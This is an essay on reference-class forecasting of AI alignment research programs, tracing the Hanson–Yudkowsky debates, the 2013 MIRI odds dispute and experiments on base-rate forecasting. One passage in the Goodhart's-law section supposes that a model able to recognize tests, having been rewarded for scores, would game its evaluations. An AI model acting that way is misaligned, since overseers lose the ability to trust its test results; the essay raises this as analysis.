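One could also count the work of AI systems by estimating how long it would have taken people. The researcher who collected the person-year estimates thought that near-genius AI systems might contribute millions of person-years of alignment research in a few years. But people would still have to plan the research, check it and independently repeat the important experiments, because they could not simply trust the AI systems.

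That leaves a minimum amount of human work, however fast AI becomes. If people must do a tenth of the job, an Apollo-sized problem still needs about 350,000 person-years from them, at least 13 times all the work people have done on alignment so far. A problem the size of steam engine safety would need only 1,500 to 3,000. For the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, people had to do almost none of the checking, because OpenAI released a machine-checked proof with it, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Nobody knows what share of the checking people will have to do for alignment, and that share may grow as AI systems produce research that is harder for people to follow.

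## Disputes over which class a program belongs to

People can agree about what happened to every past program and still give a new one very different odds, because they compare it with different programs. One person compares an alignment program to Apollo, another to work on an old question in philosophy, and a third to a start-up. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument reference-class tennis. Each side answers the other's comparison with a different one, and nothing settles which applies. According to *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, the argument ends only when someone insists on their own reference class and refuses to continue.

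### From a mailing list to LessWrong

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sent a mailing list of futurists a passage on Kahneman and Tversky's two ways of forecasting. Yudkowsky replied that no past case was similar enough to support an outside view of when advanced AI would arrive. Hanson suggested a class anyway, made up of events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing else was like them. He would count how many of these events happened and how long they took.

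Yudkowsky (2005), also in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that people who make up a class after asking the question, perhaps with an answer in mind, will tend to recall the cases that fit. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought the outside view had worked for Kahneman's curriculum team because nobody had to invent the class. Other teams had tried the same thing, and an expert in the room knew how they had fared.

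The argument resumed in 2008, when Hanson tried to predict how AI would affect the economy. He listed four earlier jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Hunters doubled in number about every 230,000 years and farmers about every 860, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson projected from this series that the next jump would cut the economy's doubling time to one to two weeks. He also warned readers to expect excuses for treating that jump as an exception.

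Yudkowsky was using the term "reference class tennis" by November 2009, in a comment on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post by the LessWrong blogger taw (taw, 2009). Two months later, taw assigned the idea that AI would transform the world to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Someone replied that taw's skepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and that this class also had a success rate of zero.

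The term "reference-class tennis" came up again in 2012, in an exchange between Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had compared advanced AI to Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky listed three signs of reference-class tennis: everyone has a different favorite class, the new case is less like the members of the class than they are like one another, and people cite the class to cut off discussion of the details. One reader complained that this definition made anyone who played the game wrong from the start. The reader also thought that insisting on the details was another way to play, because it put AI in the class of things best understood through their details.

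### How a rally goes

By 2012, participants in the dispute had proposed at least five reference classes for advanced AI. The entries for Kurzweil and Karnofsky are based on Yudkowsky's descriptions of their views.

| Person | What advanced AI resembles | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Farming and industry | Growth speeds up across the whole economy |
| taw | Prophecies of a new world | Nothing much happens |
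| Eliezer Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the start of human design | Cautious forecasters will look foolish |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Computer chips and other technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate | Progress continues, to humanity's benefit |
| Holden Karnofsky | Google Maps | AI gives advice and people act on it |

Yudkowsky offered a reference class only to show how easy it is to find one. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he points out that whatever happens, somebody's class will seem to have been right. If one AI system rapidly improves itself, people will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to farming, and if nothing happens, they will bring up the prophet Daniel. With enough classes to choose from, a match after the event is no evidence that predicting from reference classes works.

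The exchanges about taw's post included an example of how much the choice of class matters. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. In the class of things that promise eternal life, its success rate is 0%. One reader instead proposed the class of technologies that revive people from what once counted as irreversible death. Cryonics looks much better in that class, which includes heart transplants and CPR.

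The same reader explained that reference classes work because cases that share visible features often share the hidden features that determine what happens. Cryonics makes a promise similar to religion's but uses methods from medicine. Which comparison is more useful depends on whether the promise or the method determines the result, which success rates alone can't establish.

Yudkowsky suspected that people often choose a reference class to support a conclusion they have already reached, and he checked this in a dispute with Hanson about aliens. Hanson thought the obvious guide to meeting aliens was past contact between human societies. Yudkowsky said such contact had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and asked why one shouldn't extend that trend and expect very peaceful aliens. He said Hanson used nearly the same reasoning to predict that AI systems would trade with people. Pointing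 out such an inconsistency is useful because it tests whether a forecaster follows a rule or picks a class to suit each question.

Karnofsky asked for examples of software whose developers had needed to prove it safe before running it, and readers suggested encryption and the space shuttle's navigation code. One reader pointed out that an encryption scheme can fail even after a hundred people have checked the proof, because the proof describes an ideal machine. A real computer gives off heat and takes measurable time, and an attacker can use these to work out secret keys. This warning applies to alignment programs that seek mathematical guarantees, whichever class they belong to.

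### Yudkowsky's similarity test

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works well for some questions, and he has a test for which ones. The new case should differ from the members of the class no more than they differ from one another. As a rough inequality:

difference between the new case and a typical member ≤ difference between two typical members

Yudkowsky's main example is homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said 1 day before. In another study, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others expected to finish 4 days before. Both groups finished 3 days before. Yudkowsky compares each new essay to another ball drawn from a barrel that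 has already produced many similar ones. He thinks a student who insists that this time will be different is probably wrong, and he would offer the student a bet.

A planned tram line passes this test against earlier rail projects, and a new cancer drug passes it against earlier cancer drugs, which went through the same kinds of trials. An alignment moonshot fails against both classes. Rail planners know that trains work, and drug companies can tell whether a patient recovered, but alignment researchers have neither advantage.

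The test is weak when a class is very mixed, though, because almost any program would fit. The tally of presidents' technology goals contains a Moon landing, a clean car and a missile shield. These differ so much that an alignment program wouldn't stand out among them, but that doesn't make their 29% success rate a good guide to alignment. The test can rule out a class that is too narrow for the new case, but it can't show that a broad class is informative. Yudkowsky partly addresses this problem by asking forecasters to select the old cases and the new one by the same criterion. Fixing the sampling frame in advance has much the same effect.

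Yudkowsky thought no reference class was suitable for questions about advanced AI. He preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions. A funder who follows this advice still relies on some estimate of a program's chances when deciding whether to fund it. Without a reference class, that estimate will come mostly from the program's own account of itself, and such inside views are known to be too optimistic.

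### The case for a rough class

Hanson's main defense of the outside view, written in 2005, was that the inside view is so often bad that even a "crude outside view" is usually a big improvement. He compared it to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear. In 2009 taw argued that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone can realistically expect. Paul Christiano made the related point in a March 2013 essay that every event is unprecedented in some sense, so being unprecedented can't be enough to excuse a case from comparison.

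The best evidence for this side comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts and found that simple statistical models generally beat them. Experts with one big theory of the world did particularly badly. Political forecasters could choose among many classes, so having a choice doesn't always ruin the method. But Tetlock asked about events that would be settled within a few years, in a field with a long record, and an alignment moonshot has neither advantage.

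The two sides also argued over forecasts of twenty years or more. Defenders of the outside view pointed to economic growth, which has continued at 2% or 3% a year despite repeated fears that some resource would run out, from coal in the nineteenth century to oil more recently. Yudkowsky suspected cherry-picking and listed flight, nuclear weapons, the Moon landing and the internet, which he thought an outside view would have missed. Defenders replied that none of these had changed the growth rate. Both sides drew their examples from memory. A forecast of growth can also be right while every forecast about particular inventions is wrong, and judging a moonshot means forecasting a particular invention.

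taw's own class has done badly since. It implied that superhuman AI had almost no chance, and by the end of 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. A record with no successes never justified 0% in any case. Laplace's rule gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures, or about 1% after a hundred failed prophecies. taw had a fair question for the other side, however, and asked for evidence that Yudkowsky's weak causal predictions did better than chance. Hanson agreed that someone should collect old forecasts, sort them by method and see which had been right. That would have told both sides more than another rally.

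Hanson also denied that he was trying to end the discussion. He wrote that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his replies went well beyond the growth series. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. An outside view uses surface features that everyone can see and a short chain of inference, while an inside view uses a longer chain and concepts with less of a track record, such as "self-improving". On this view, the two sides should compare how reliable their concepts have been. Yudkowsky instead proposed dropping the labels, listing the events themselves and asking how much we can infer from them about the new case. Either method would improve most arguments about moonshots, and they can be used together.

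### Whether to stop saying "outside view"

By 2021 people were using "outside view" for many things besides reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed that everyone drop the phrase. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. His lists of things people called outside views and inside views both included one well-known model of AI timelines. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the phrase involved a reference class.

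Kokotajlo's main complaint was that the other methods had gained credibility from evidence that didn't support them. The experiments on homework and shopping support using past cases, but not dismissing strange ideas. If a funder hears that "on the outside view" a moonshot will fail, the speaker may mean that 17 of 20 similar programs failed, that respected researchers have doubts, or that the plan sounds like science fiction. The funder should give these very different weights. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, and to call a comparison an analogy when the sample is small or the cases are only loosely similar.

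Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling the same habits "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo replied that this would still help, because the new phrase makes it natural to ask which class is being used and why.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, disagreed with the proposal. In his experience people usually made clear which trend or group of experts they meant, and he didn't mind asking when they hadn't. He preferred a smaller change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view", since there is always more than one. He thought that if people trusted such arguments too much, others should say so directly and leave the vocabulary alone. He also thought most items on Kokotajlo's list were alike in relying on how often claims of a certain kind turn out to be true. For example, someone who reads on a street flyer that the government is hoarding a cure for cancer can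 reject the claim without knowing any medicine, since almost all such flyers are wrong.

In Garfinkel's best example, some forecasters had argued that AI had become about as intelligent as insects just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers matched the human brain. Garfinkel noted that smart people had formed the same impression before. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated insect-level AI to the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec thought computers had reached that level shortly before 1990. This is a good use of a reference class because its members are earlier versions of the same judgment. But the record showed only that the impression was unreliable. AI has since advanced so fast that the forecasters who expected rapid progress were more accurate than their argument justified.

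Kokotajlo and Garfinkel disagreed less than it seemed, since both wanted forecasters to name their method and the cases they used. For a moonshot, this matters more than whether forecasters use the phrase "outside view", because nobody can check an outside view without knowing which programs it includes.

### When an explanation settles the class

Some disputes over the reference class end when people learn why the past cases turned out as they did, because nobody needs to argue about the class once a model explains the cases well. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, describes the outside view as ordinary induction, much like fitting a regression to the features of past projects. The outside view helps when someone's model of a case leaves out something important or when people have a known bias.

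Armstrong's example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schools rewarded for test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching better. Central banks also steer by a measure, the size of the economy, and people could argue at length about whether they belong in the same class as the schools. The explanation for the law settles the question, because the law applies when those who gain from a better score can also influence it. A school controls its own scores and gains by inflating them, but a shoe factory has almost no effect on national output and no reason to falsify its sales to move interest rates.

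The same reasoning applies to some alignment methods. If a model can recognize a test and was rewarded in training for good scores, it is in the same position as the school. A forecaster who knows this has reason to distrust the model's test results, even without finding a class of past programs that the method belongs to.

Until researchers found the yellow fever virus in wild monkeys, the outside view would have been the best guide to the eradication campaign's chances, had there been a record of other such campaigns. After that, the record would hardly have mattered, because the virus could keep returning from the monkeys. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why alignment research programs succeed or fail, so people keep arguing about which reference class a program belongs to.

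Armstrong was skeptical of Hanson's growth series, which has few data points and, he thought, no single cause. A reader replied that the last three jumps might share a cause, such as changes in how innovations spread. If researchers confirmed that cause, the series would be much better evidence. Armstrong made an exception for claims about human bias, which he thought hold across very different cases because the people making the forecasts are alike.

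### The 2013 debate over MIRI

The argument then turned to the odds of a single alignment program, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Peter Hurford (2013), who was comparing MIRI with other places to give money, asked in *How Does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* what that estimate rested on and what would count as success. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered that success meant building a "Friendly AI", an advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. He thought MIRI had a reasonable chance largely because almost nobody else was working on the problem. A reader pointed out that this was a reason to expect progress rather than success, since MIRI had one chance to get it right and was racing against people with an easier task.

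Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, was one of the strongest critics of the high estimates. He thought MIRI was worth funding but had less than a 10% chance of being what saved the world from catastrophe. These views are compatible. Governments had spent over $100 million on tracking asteroids, when the yearly risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was about 1 in 100 million. Even if that money eliminated the risk for a century, it reduced the chance of such an impact by only one in a million. At the same price, a reduction of ten percentage points would be worth $10 trillion. A small organization could therefore deserve its budget with odds far below 10%, so its supporters didn't need to insist on a higher figure.

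### Philosophy as the reference class

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked on some of the same questions as MIRI, put Yudkowsky in the class of philosophers who think they have found the right answer, and whose answers nearly all turn out to be wrong or at least incomplete. In a longer post that August, Dai argued that any design for a Friendly AI builds in many philosophical assumptions, for instance about what is good or how to make decisions, and that a powerful AI might then make them permanent. Philosophers have settled almost none of their important questions, and Dai doubted that one team could settle several of them and know that it had.

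Dai also quoted Yudkowsky's own conditions for trusting the outside view (causally similar problems, widespread optimism and frequent unforeseen trouble) and asked whether anyone could show that they didn't apply. This was a stronger argument than offering a new class, because Yudkowsky had already accepted the conditions.

Some readers replied that the record of philosophy suffers from a selection effect, the reverse of survivorship bias, in which the successes are missing from the sample. When people solve a philosophical problem, it becomes part of science, so only the unsolved ones are still called philosophy. Galileo, Descartes and Newton all thought of their work as philosophy.

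The philosopher David Chalmers had already suggested a way to measure it. A 2009 survey of about a thousand professional philosophers found them split on major questions, typically between 50–50 and 70–30. But a survey of current questions will always find disagreement, in physics as well as in philosophy. Chalmers wanted surveys of what people considered the big questions in 1611, 1711, 1811 and so on, both in philosophy and in other fields, so that one could count how many had since been settled. He predicted that philosophy would do much worse than the sciences. Nobody carried out such surveys at the time, so his prediction is untested, but the method would remove the selection effect because it fixes the list of questions before anyone knows the answers.

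Dai answered the selection argument by looking at which problems had left philosophy. They were generally ones where people could check a proposed answer by a mathematical proof or an experiment, and the problems in designing a Friendly AI didn't seem checkable in these ways. One reader objected that nobody can tell in advance which problems will be easy. That is often true, but it is sometimes clear beforehand whether an answer can be checked. The recent surge in AI mathematics fits Dai's distinction, since computers can verify proofs in that field. Dai's argument was probably the most informative in the debate, because it narrowed the class by a feature that people can often observe at the start and that plausibly affects the outcome.

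Yudkowsky rejected this reference class because philosophers who couldn't agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", with different ways of thinking. He named one person whose failure would have worried him, Gary Drescher. He also thought the true answers to such problems were short once the confusion was gone. Dai replied that the answer to P versus NP fits in a single bit but is still hard to find. Dai then asked about the inventors of utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical ideal of how to learn from evidence), who thought much as Yudkowsky did but had all missed problems that others found later.

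Dai's list offered some evidence, but three cases chosen from memory are a weak sample. Yudkowsky's reply mostly relabeled his own case. He applied his similarity test to his way of thinking, which outsiders couldn't easily measure, and got a class with one member. Almost any founder could do the same. For his reply to count as evidence, he would have had to show that people who think the way he does solve such problems more often than others.

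Dai worried less that MIRI would fail than that it would reach a wrong answer and believe it was right. This outcome is separate from failure, and the base rate of success for moonshots doesn't measure it.

### Whether alignment needs philosophy at all

Paul Christiano objected instead that the class didn't matter because alignment need not require solving philosophical problems. People could build AI systems that pursue what their users would want after longer thought, or that keep people in control of decisions. Whether such a system works is mostly an empirical question, though it is hard to test. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, and they are unlikely to all depend on the same impossible step. Christiano asked Dai to name one philosophical problem that people had to solve before human-level AI arrived.

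Dai couldn't name one, because each design would have its own. A design that leaves people in control requires defining what control means when the AI influences every choice they make. Dai also doubted that hard-to-test empirical questions, such as finding every security hole in a program, were any easier. And competitors who skipped the safety work would get ahead of those who did it.

The dispute extended to the problem's name. Christiano and Shulman called it "AI control", and Dai objected that this put it in the same class as aircraft flight control, an engineering problem that can be solved with money and staff. If the hard part was philosophy, people who used the name would underestimate the difficulty and expect too much from a larger budget. Dai was right that a label can make people assume a base rate without noticing. But there was also a substantive disagreement, which people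 can investigate, about whether partial solutions add up.

Shulman's main argument was that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should do it in less than a month. The arithmetic holds, since 50 years divided by 1,200 is about two weeks. Dai replied that such systems might be much better at making AI more capable than at philosophy, and that people couldn't check so much work in a month. Neither needed a reference class to make these claims, and experiments could support or undermine each one.

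Christiano was partly right, since developers have built language models with a good grasp of human values without settling what goodness is. That counts against the claim that every useful step needs a philosophical solution first. It doesn't show that the models will act on those values once people can no longer check their work, which was the harder part of Dai's worry.

### Start-ups as the reference class

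Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate the odds of such an attempt, and that any rule implying Friendly AI was impossible would also have ruled out Google and Apple. Shulman answered that start-up statistics are neither magic nor especially hard to use. A forecaster can start with the success rates of founders with similar experience and add the judgment of top investors. He thought this method would have given the young Apple a medium chance of doing fairly well and "maybe 1-in-100 to 1-in-1000 odds of enormous success".

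The rule Yudkowsky attacked gives a company low odds of becoming a giant, but it doesn't rule out Apple. At those odds, we would expect between 3 and 30 giants among 3,000 equally promising companies. Yudkowsky picked two giants after the fact, which is survivorship bias.

If a donor had taken Shulman's range for Apple as the prior for MIRI and started from 1 in 100, reaching 10% would have required evidence 11 times as likely if MIRI was going to succeed as if it was going to fail. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the evidence would have had to be 111 times as likely. Yudkowsky pointed to his Harry Potter story, which had become hugely popular online and which he had used to recruit winners of international mathematics contests. He thought a cautious forecaster would have called this impossible. Shulman asked when Yudkowsky had predicted this success, and listed earlier projects of his that had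 come to nothing, including a programming language and a plan to build AI by 2015. Yudkowsky had been confident about those too, so his confidence was little evidence that a project would succeed.

Dai added that a person who does one surprising thing becomes more likely to do others of similar difficulty in related fields, but is still unlikely to solve much harder problems. There is also a selection effect, which Yudkowsky found interesting. New acquaintances have usually heard of someone because of an earlier success, so they can't treat that success as a fresh test.

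The two sides also argued over Quixey, a search company. Yudkowsky had thought its idea too weak, while a friend, Michael Vassar, said it would succeed because its founder would succeed at anything. By 2013 the company had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, and he considered the matter decided in Vassar's favor. Shulman replied that Vassar had praised many people in the same way and that most had not done as well. Quixey was still a censored case at the time, meaning its final outcome was unknown, and it closed in 2017.

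Start-ups are a doubtful reference class for alignment. A company can change its product and still succeed, while MIRI had defined success as one particular result. Customers also tell a company within months whether its product works. But Shulman used the figures mainly to show how far personal qualities can raise the odds, and the class suited that purpose. He said he would happily predict a great career for an outstanding young scientist. He would need far more evidence to expect one person to make ten discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, since nobody has ever made that many. He thought MIRI's plan required something similar.

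He also noticed that Yudkowsky's views on how hard AI was to build, how competent other institutions were and how productive MIRI would be all implied that MIRI mattered more, while other people's views on the same questions had mixed implications. Armstrong later defended this use of the outside view as a check for bias.

Yudkowsky asked what achievement would show that Shulman's approach was wrong. Shulman suggested that independent AI researchers judge the output of MIRI's workshops without knowing who had produced it, or that MIRI list its plans for the next one, three and five years so that he could choose one to bet on. Yudkowsky thought academics were poor judges of unusual ideas. Shulman's offer was still more useful than any of the analogies, because it would have produced new evidence in a year or two, whichever reference class was right.

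Yudkowsky considered the whole question a distraction. He thought people should work on the hardest part of the problem and watch for opportunities, because success seldom comes by the planned route. This may be good advice for a researcher, but Hurford was a donor with several other options. When Shulman listed some of those options, Yudkowsky said he found such comparisons much more useful than general objections.

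MIRI's mathematical program later ended without solving alignment, which fits the low estimates but is weak evidence about who was right. A program with a 10% chance of success has a 90% chance of failure, and one with a 1% chance of success has a 99% chance of failure, so the result favors the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. No single program can settle a dispute between two low priors, so it is worth collecting samples of many programs.

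### When AI itself changes the odds

A newer argument against using a base rate is that AI has changed the conditions behind it. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that historical rates of individual impact no longer apply once models can draft a paper, prove a lemma or start a company in an afternoon. It warns that normal base rates can be "pathetically overconservative" in such conditions, a phrase Yudkowsky used in 2010.

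Mathematics has supported the argument that the old rules no longer apply, since the historical half-life of conjectures was a poor guide to 2026. But people have often made this claim, and such claims form a reference class of their own with a mixed record. Hanson's example in 2008 was the dot-com boom, when investors said it about internet companies that later collapsed.

In mathematics, the convincing evidence was the number of Erdős problems solved each month. Someone who thinks AI has made past alignment programs a poor guide to new ones could look for similar evidence. They would need a list of open alignment problems, a test for each that skeptics accept in advance, and a record of how many get solved each month.

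## Choosing and combining several reference classes

People can argue about reference classes for a long time, partly because every case belongs to many of them. In *The Logic of Chance*, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an invented patient, John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. Suppose that a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but Smith's doctor can't use them to decide whether to send him there, because nobody has counted what happens to English people with tuberculosis.

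Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Under this rule, a doctor with good records on English tuberculosis patients should use those records rather than records on English people in general. But the rule doesn't determine which class to use when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as in John Smith's case. It also doesn't specify how many cases a statistic needs to be reliable.

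The classes can shrink quickly. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 post by a forecaster with an outstanding tournament record, asks how long Kim Jong Un is likely to live. The life expectancy of North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. One could also look at dictators, or at dictators of small countries. A class limited to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear program would contain only Kim, who is still alive.

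Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main theories of probability all have versions of the problem, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Some philosophers define a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, but they still have to say which features of an alignment program belong to the set-up. Others define it as a personal degree of belief. If any consistent beliefs are acceptable, a funder can't use the theory to choose a probability, and if beliefs should match known frequencies, the funder has to decide which ones. Hájek thought that the theories that seem to escape the problem do so by leaving it unclear why anyone should act on a probability.

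Hájek himself proposed treating every probability as conditional. The chance of success given that a program is mathematical and the chance given that it has a four-year deadline are then different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. He conceded that this doesn't settle which one to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly concludes that the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

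*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes thousands of forecasts, even though they can't solve it for any one individual. An insurer can check its forecasts against the results for smokers, drivers and people over 60, and correct them wherever they are off. But a funder of alignment moonshots makes perhaps a dozen such forecasts in a career and may never learn how some of them turned out.

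### Similarity and sample size

Reichenbach's rule favors narrow classes because their members resemble the new case, but a small class gives a noisy estimate. If the true success rate in a class is p and the class has n independent cases, the typical error comes from

error² = (difference between the class's true rate and the program's)² + p(1 − p)/n

Suppose a program's real chance of success is 20%. A perfectly matched class of five cases has a typical error of 18 percentage points. A broader class of 200 cases, whose true rate is 30%, has a typical error of 10.5 points, so it gives a better estimate despite being a worse match. The matched class becomes more accurate once it has about 15 cases. A description narrow enough to match an alignment program well would rarely cover 15 finished programs.

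This calculation requires knowing a program's true chance, which nobody knows in advance, but a forecaster can test a way of choosing classes on cases that have already ended. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) does this with data on 21,808 American companies. For each company, the researchers picked a set of peers that resembled it in some respect, used the peers' later sales growth as the forecast, and compared that forecast with the company's own growth. If the method works, a tenth of companies should fall in the lowest tenth of their peers' growth figures, another tenth in the next lowest, and so on.

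Grouping companies by past operating margin (the share of sales left after running costs) worked better than grouping them by industry, which is probably where most people would have started. Other AI research, the obvious class for an alignment moonshot, could similarly be a poor choice, but too few moonshots have finished to find out.

Tests like this can also mislead, as the 14 technology goals announced by American presidents show. If a forecaster predicts each goal's chance of success from the success rate of the other 13, the average squared error is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If the forecaster instead splits the goals into uncrewed satellites (three successes in three), projects with astronauts (one in five) and everything else (none in six), and predicts each goal from the rest of its group, the error falls to 0.09. But it's easy to draw groups that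 lower the error after seeing the results.

Researchers who forecast company earnings have a standard protection against this. *Forecasting Earnings Using k Nearest Neighbor Matching* (2021) matches each company with others that once had a similar run of earnings, and uses those companies' subsequent earnings as the forecast. According to another version of the paper, *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors*, the researchers used only data from 1979 to 1995 to choose how many years of earnings to compare and how many matches to use, so that they could test the method on later years. They also allowed a match only if its result would already have been known at the time of the forecast. For forecasts one year ahead, the average error was about 27% smaller than that of a popular regression model.

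For moonshots, one could choose the classes using programs that began before 1980 and test them on later ones. But even a long list of programs would leave only a few dozen cases in each half, enough to reject a very bad class but not to choose between two reasonable ones.

### Experiments on whether reference classes help

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests of whether people forecast better with a reference class. In the test on private-equity investments, a reference class performed better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise. A group at a private-equity company forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps the investment would have to go through, and the median forecast was about 50%. The group then used a table to compare the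 investment with categories of similar ones, and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

That should have worried the group, but the investment was still running, so the exercise as described doesn't show which figure was more accurate. It does show that investors may know the record and still not use it until someone asks, as happened with Seymour Fox on the curriculum team.

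The other test had known results. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain that the researchers forecast the box-office revenue of 19 widely released films. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other features, and rated how similar it was to earlier films. The forecast was an average of the earlier films' revenues, weighted by similarity:

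forecast = sum of (similarity × revenue) / sum of similarities

If three earlier films made $20 million, $60 million and $200 million, and their similarity scores are 6, 3 and 1, the similarity-weighted forecast is $50 million, compared with a plain average of $93 million. On average, the weighted forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

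Nineteen films is a small sample, and film studios have thousands of past releases to draw on, though they don't seem to use many of them. The head of a major studio told McKinsey that a typical revenue forecast used one comparable film, and that the most ever used was two. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* also criticizes Lovallo and colleagues for leaving the choice of comparable cases to judgment, which can bring back the bias the method is supposed to remove.

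To try similarity ratings on a new alignment program, raters could read descriptions of old research programs, with the names and outcomes removed, and score how much each resembles the new one. This would be hard with Apollo, which most people would recognize from almost any accurate description.

The largest experiment took place in forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training, which took at most an hour, taught people to use comparison classes and base rates, average independent evidence, consult statistical models and watch for common biases. Each year the forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

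The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% for an event that occurs scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Tournament | Untrained forecasters | Forecasters with probability training | Improvement in average Brier score |
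|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 152 | 119 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 205 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 97 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

These are modest gains, but the researchers found them four years running, and the training took little effort. It is less clear how much of the gain came from reference classes. In the last year, trained forecasters marked which of ten principles they had used. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores. Forecasts that cited them had an average score of 0.17, against 0.42 for all forecasts that cited any principle. But the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and may have done so mainly on questions with a good one, which would tend to be easier.

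A result from the first year also counts against giving reference classes all the credit. Another 113 volunteers instead received scenario training, which taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and think through the best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, about the same as with probability training. So an hour spent learning to think carefully about the details of a case seems to have helped as much as an hour on base rates and statistics.

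None of these experiments resembles the task of judging a moonshot. The tournament questions closed within months, the films had thousands of predecessors, and the investors knew what counted as a good return. The experiments support using past cases in general, but they give no reason to trust any particular reference class for alignment.

### Using more than one class

In a 2023 interview, Kahneman said that the right class for the curriculum project had been fairly obvious, but that other cases were harder. A new film, for example, could be compared with its director's earlier work or with other films in its genre. He thought Flyvbjerg would probably advise looking at the statistics for several classes. If they roughly agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more.

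*Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) gives a procedure for combining reference classes that borrows from statistics and machine learning. Outside views are most useful when the same causes drive the past cases and the new one. Inside views do better when people understand those causes well and few similar cases exist. When neither condition holds, Muehlhauser recommends combining several outside views into a preliminary estimate, then adjusting it with inside information. Alignment meets neither condition, because it has few close precedents and nobody understands what makes a program succeed.

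*Multitudinous outside views* accepts the objection that choosing which outside views to combine, and how much weight to give each, is itself an inside view. It argues that every reference class depends on some model of how the world works. A demographer and a political scientist would put Kim in different classes because they think different things will determine how long he lives. Fixing the list of classes before looking at the program at least limits the forecaster's freedom to steer the result.

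Compiling a reference class also need not take long. McKinsey Quarterly recounts how Kalev Sepp, a former American special-forces officer, compiled a class of 53 counterinsurgency campaigns in little more than 36 hours, to help improve the army's strategy in Iraq in 2004. A list made that quickly will miss obscure cases, but it is much better than relying on one or two famous wars.

More classes are not always better, however. The same post gives the example of forecasting Tesla's share price six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but it was $1,800 when the forecast was made, so that record was useless. Other car makers and other companies with large losses were no better as reference classes. The forecaster ignored all of these and used the prices of options, which show how much movement traders expect. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning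 for Strategic Decisions?* similarly suggests that a large stock of business analogies may even be a disadvantage for someone who can't match them well. Kodak successfully modeled its camera and film business on Gillette, but the paper raises the question of whether such stories show the power of analogy or are just "the visible survivors".

Overlap between reference classes can also distort an estimate. A forecaster who averages the success rates from the tally of presidents' goals and from Cohen and Noll's six federal programs counts the supersonic airliner twice.

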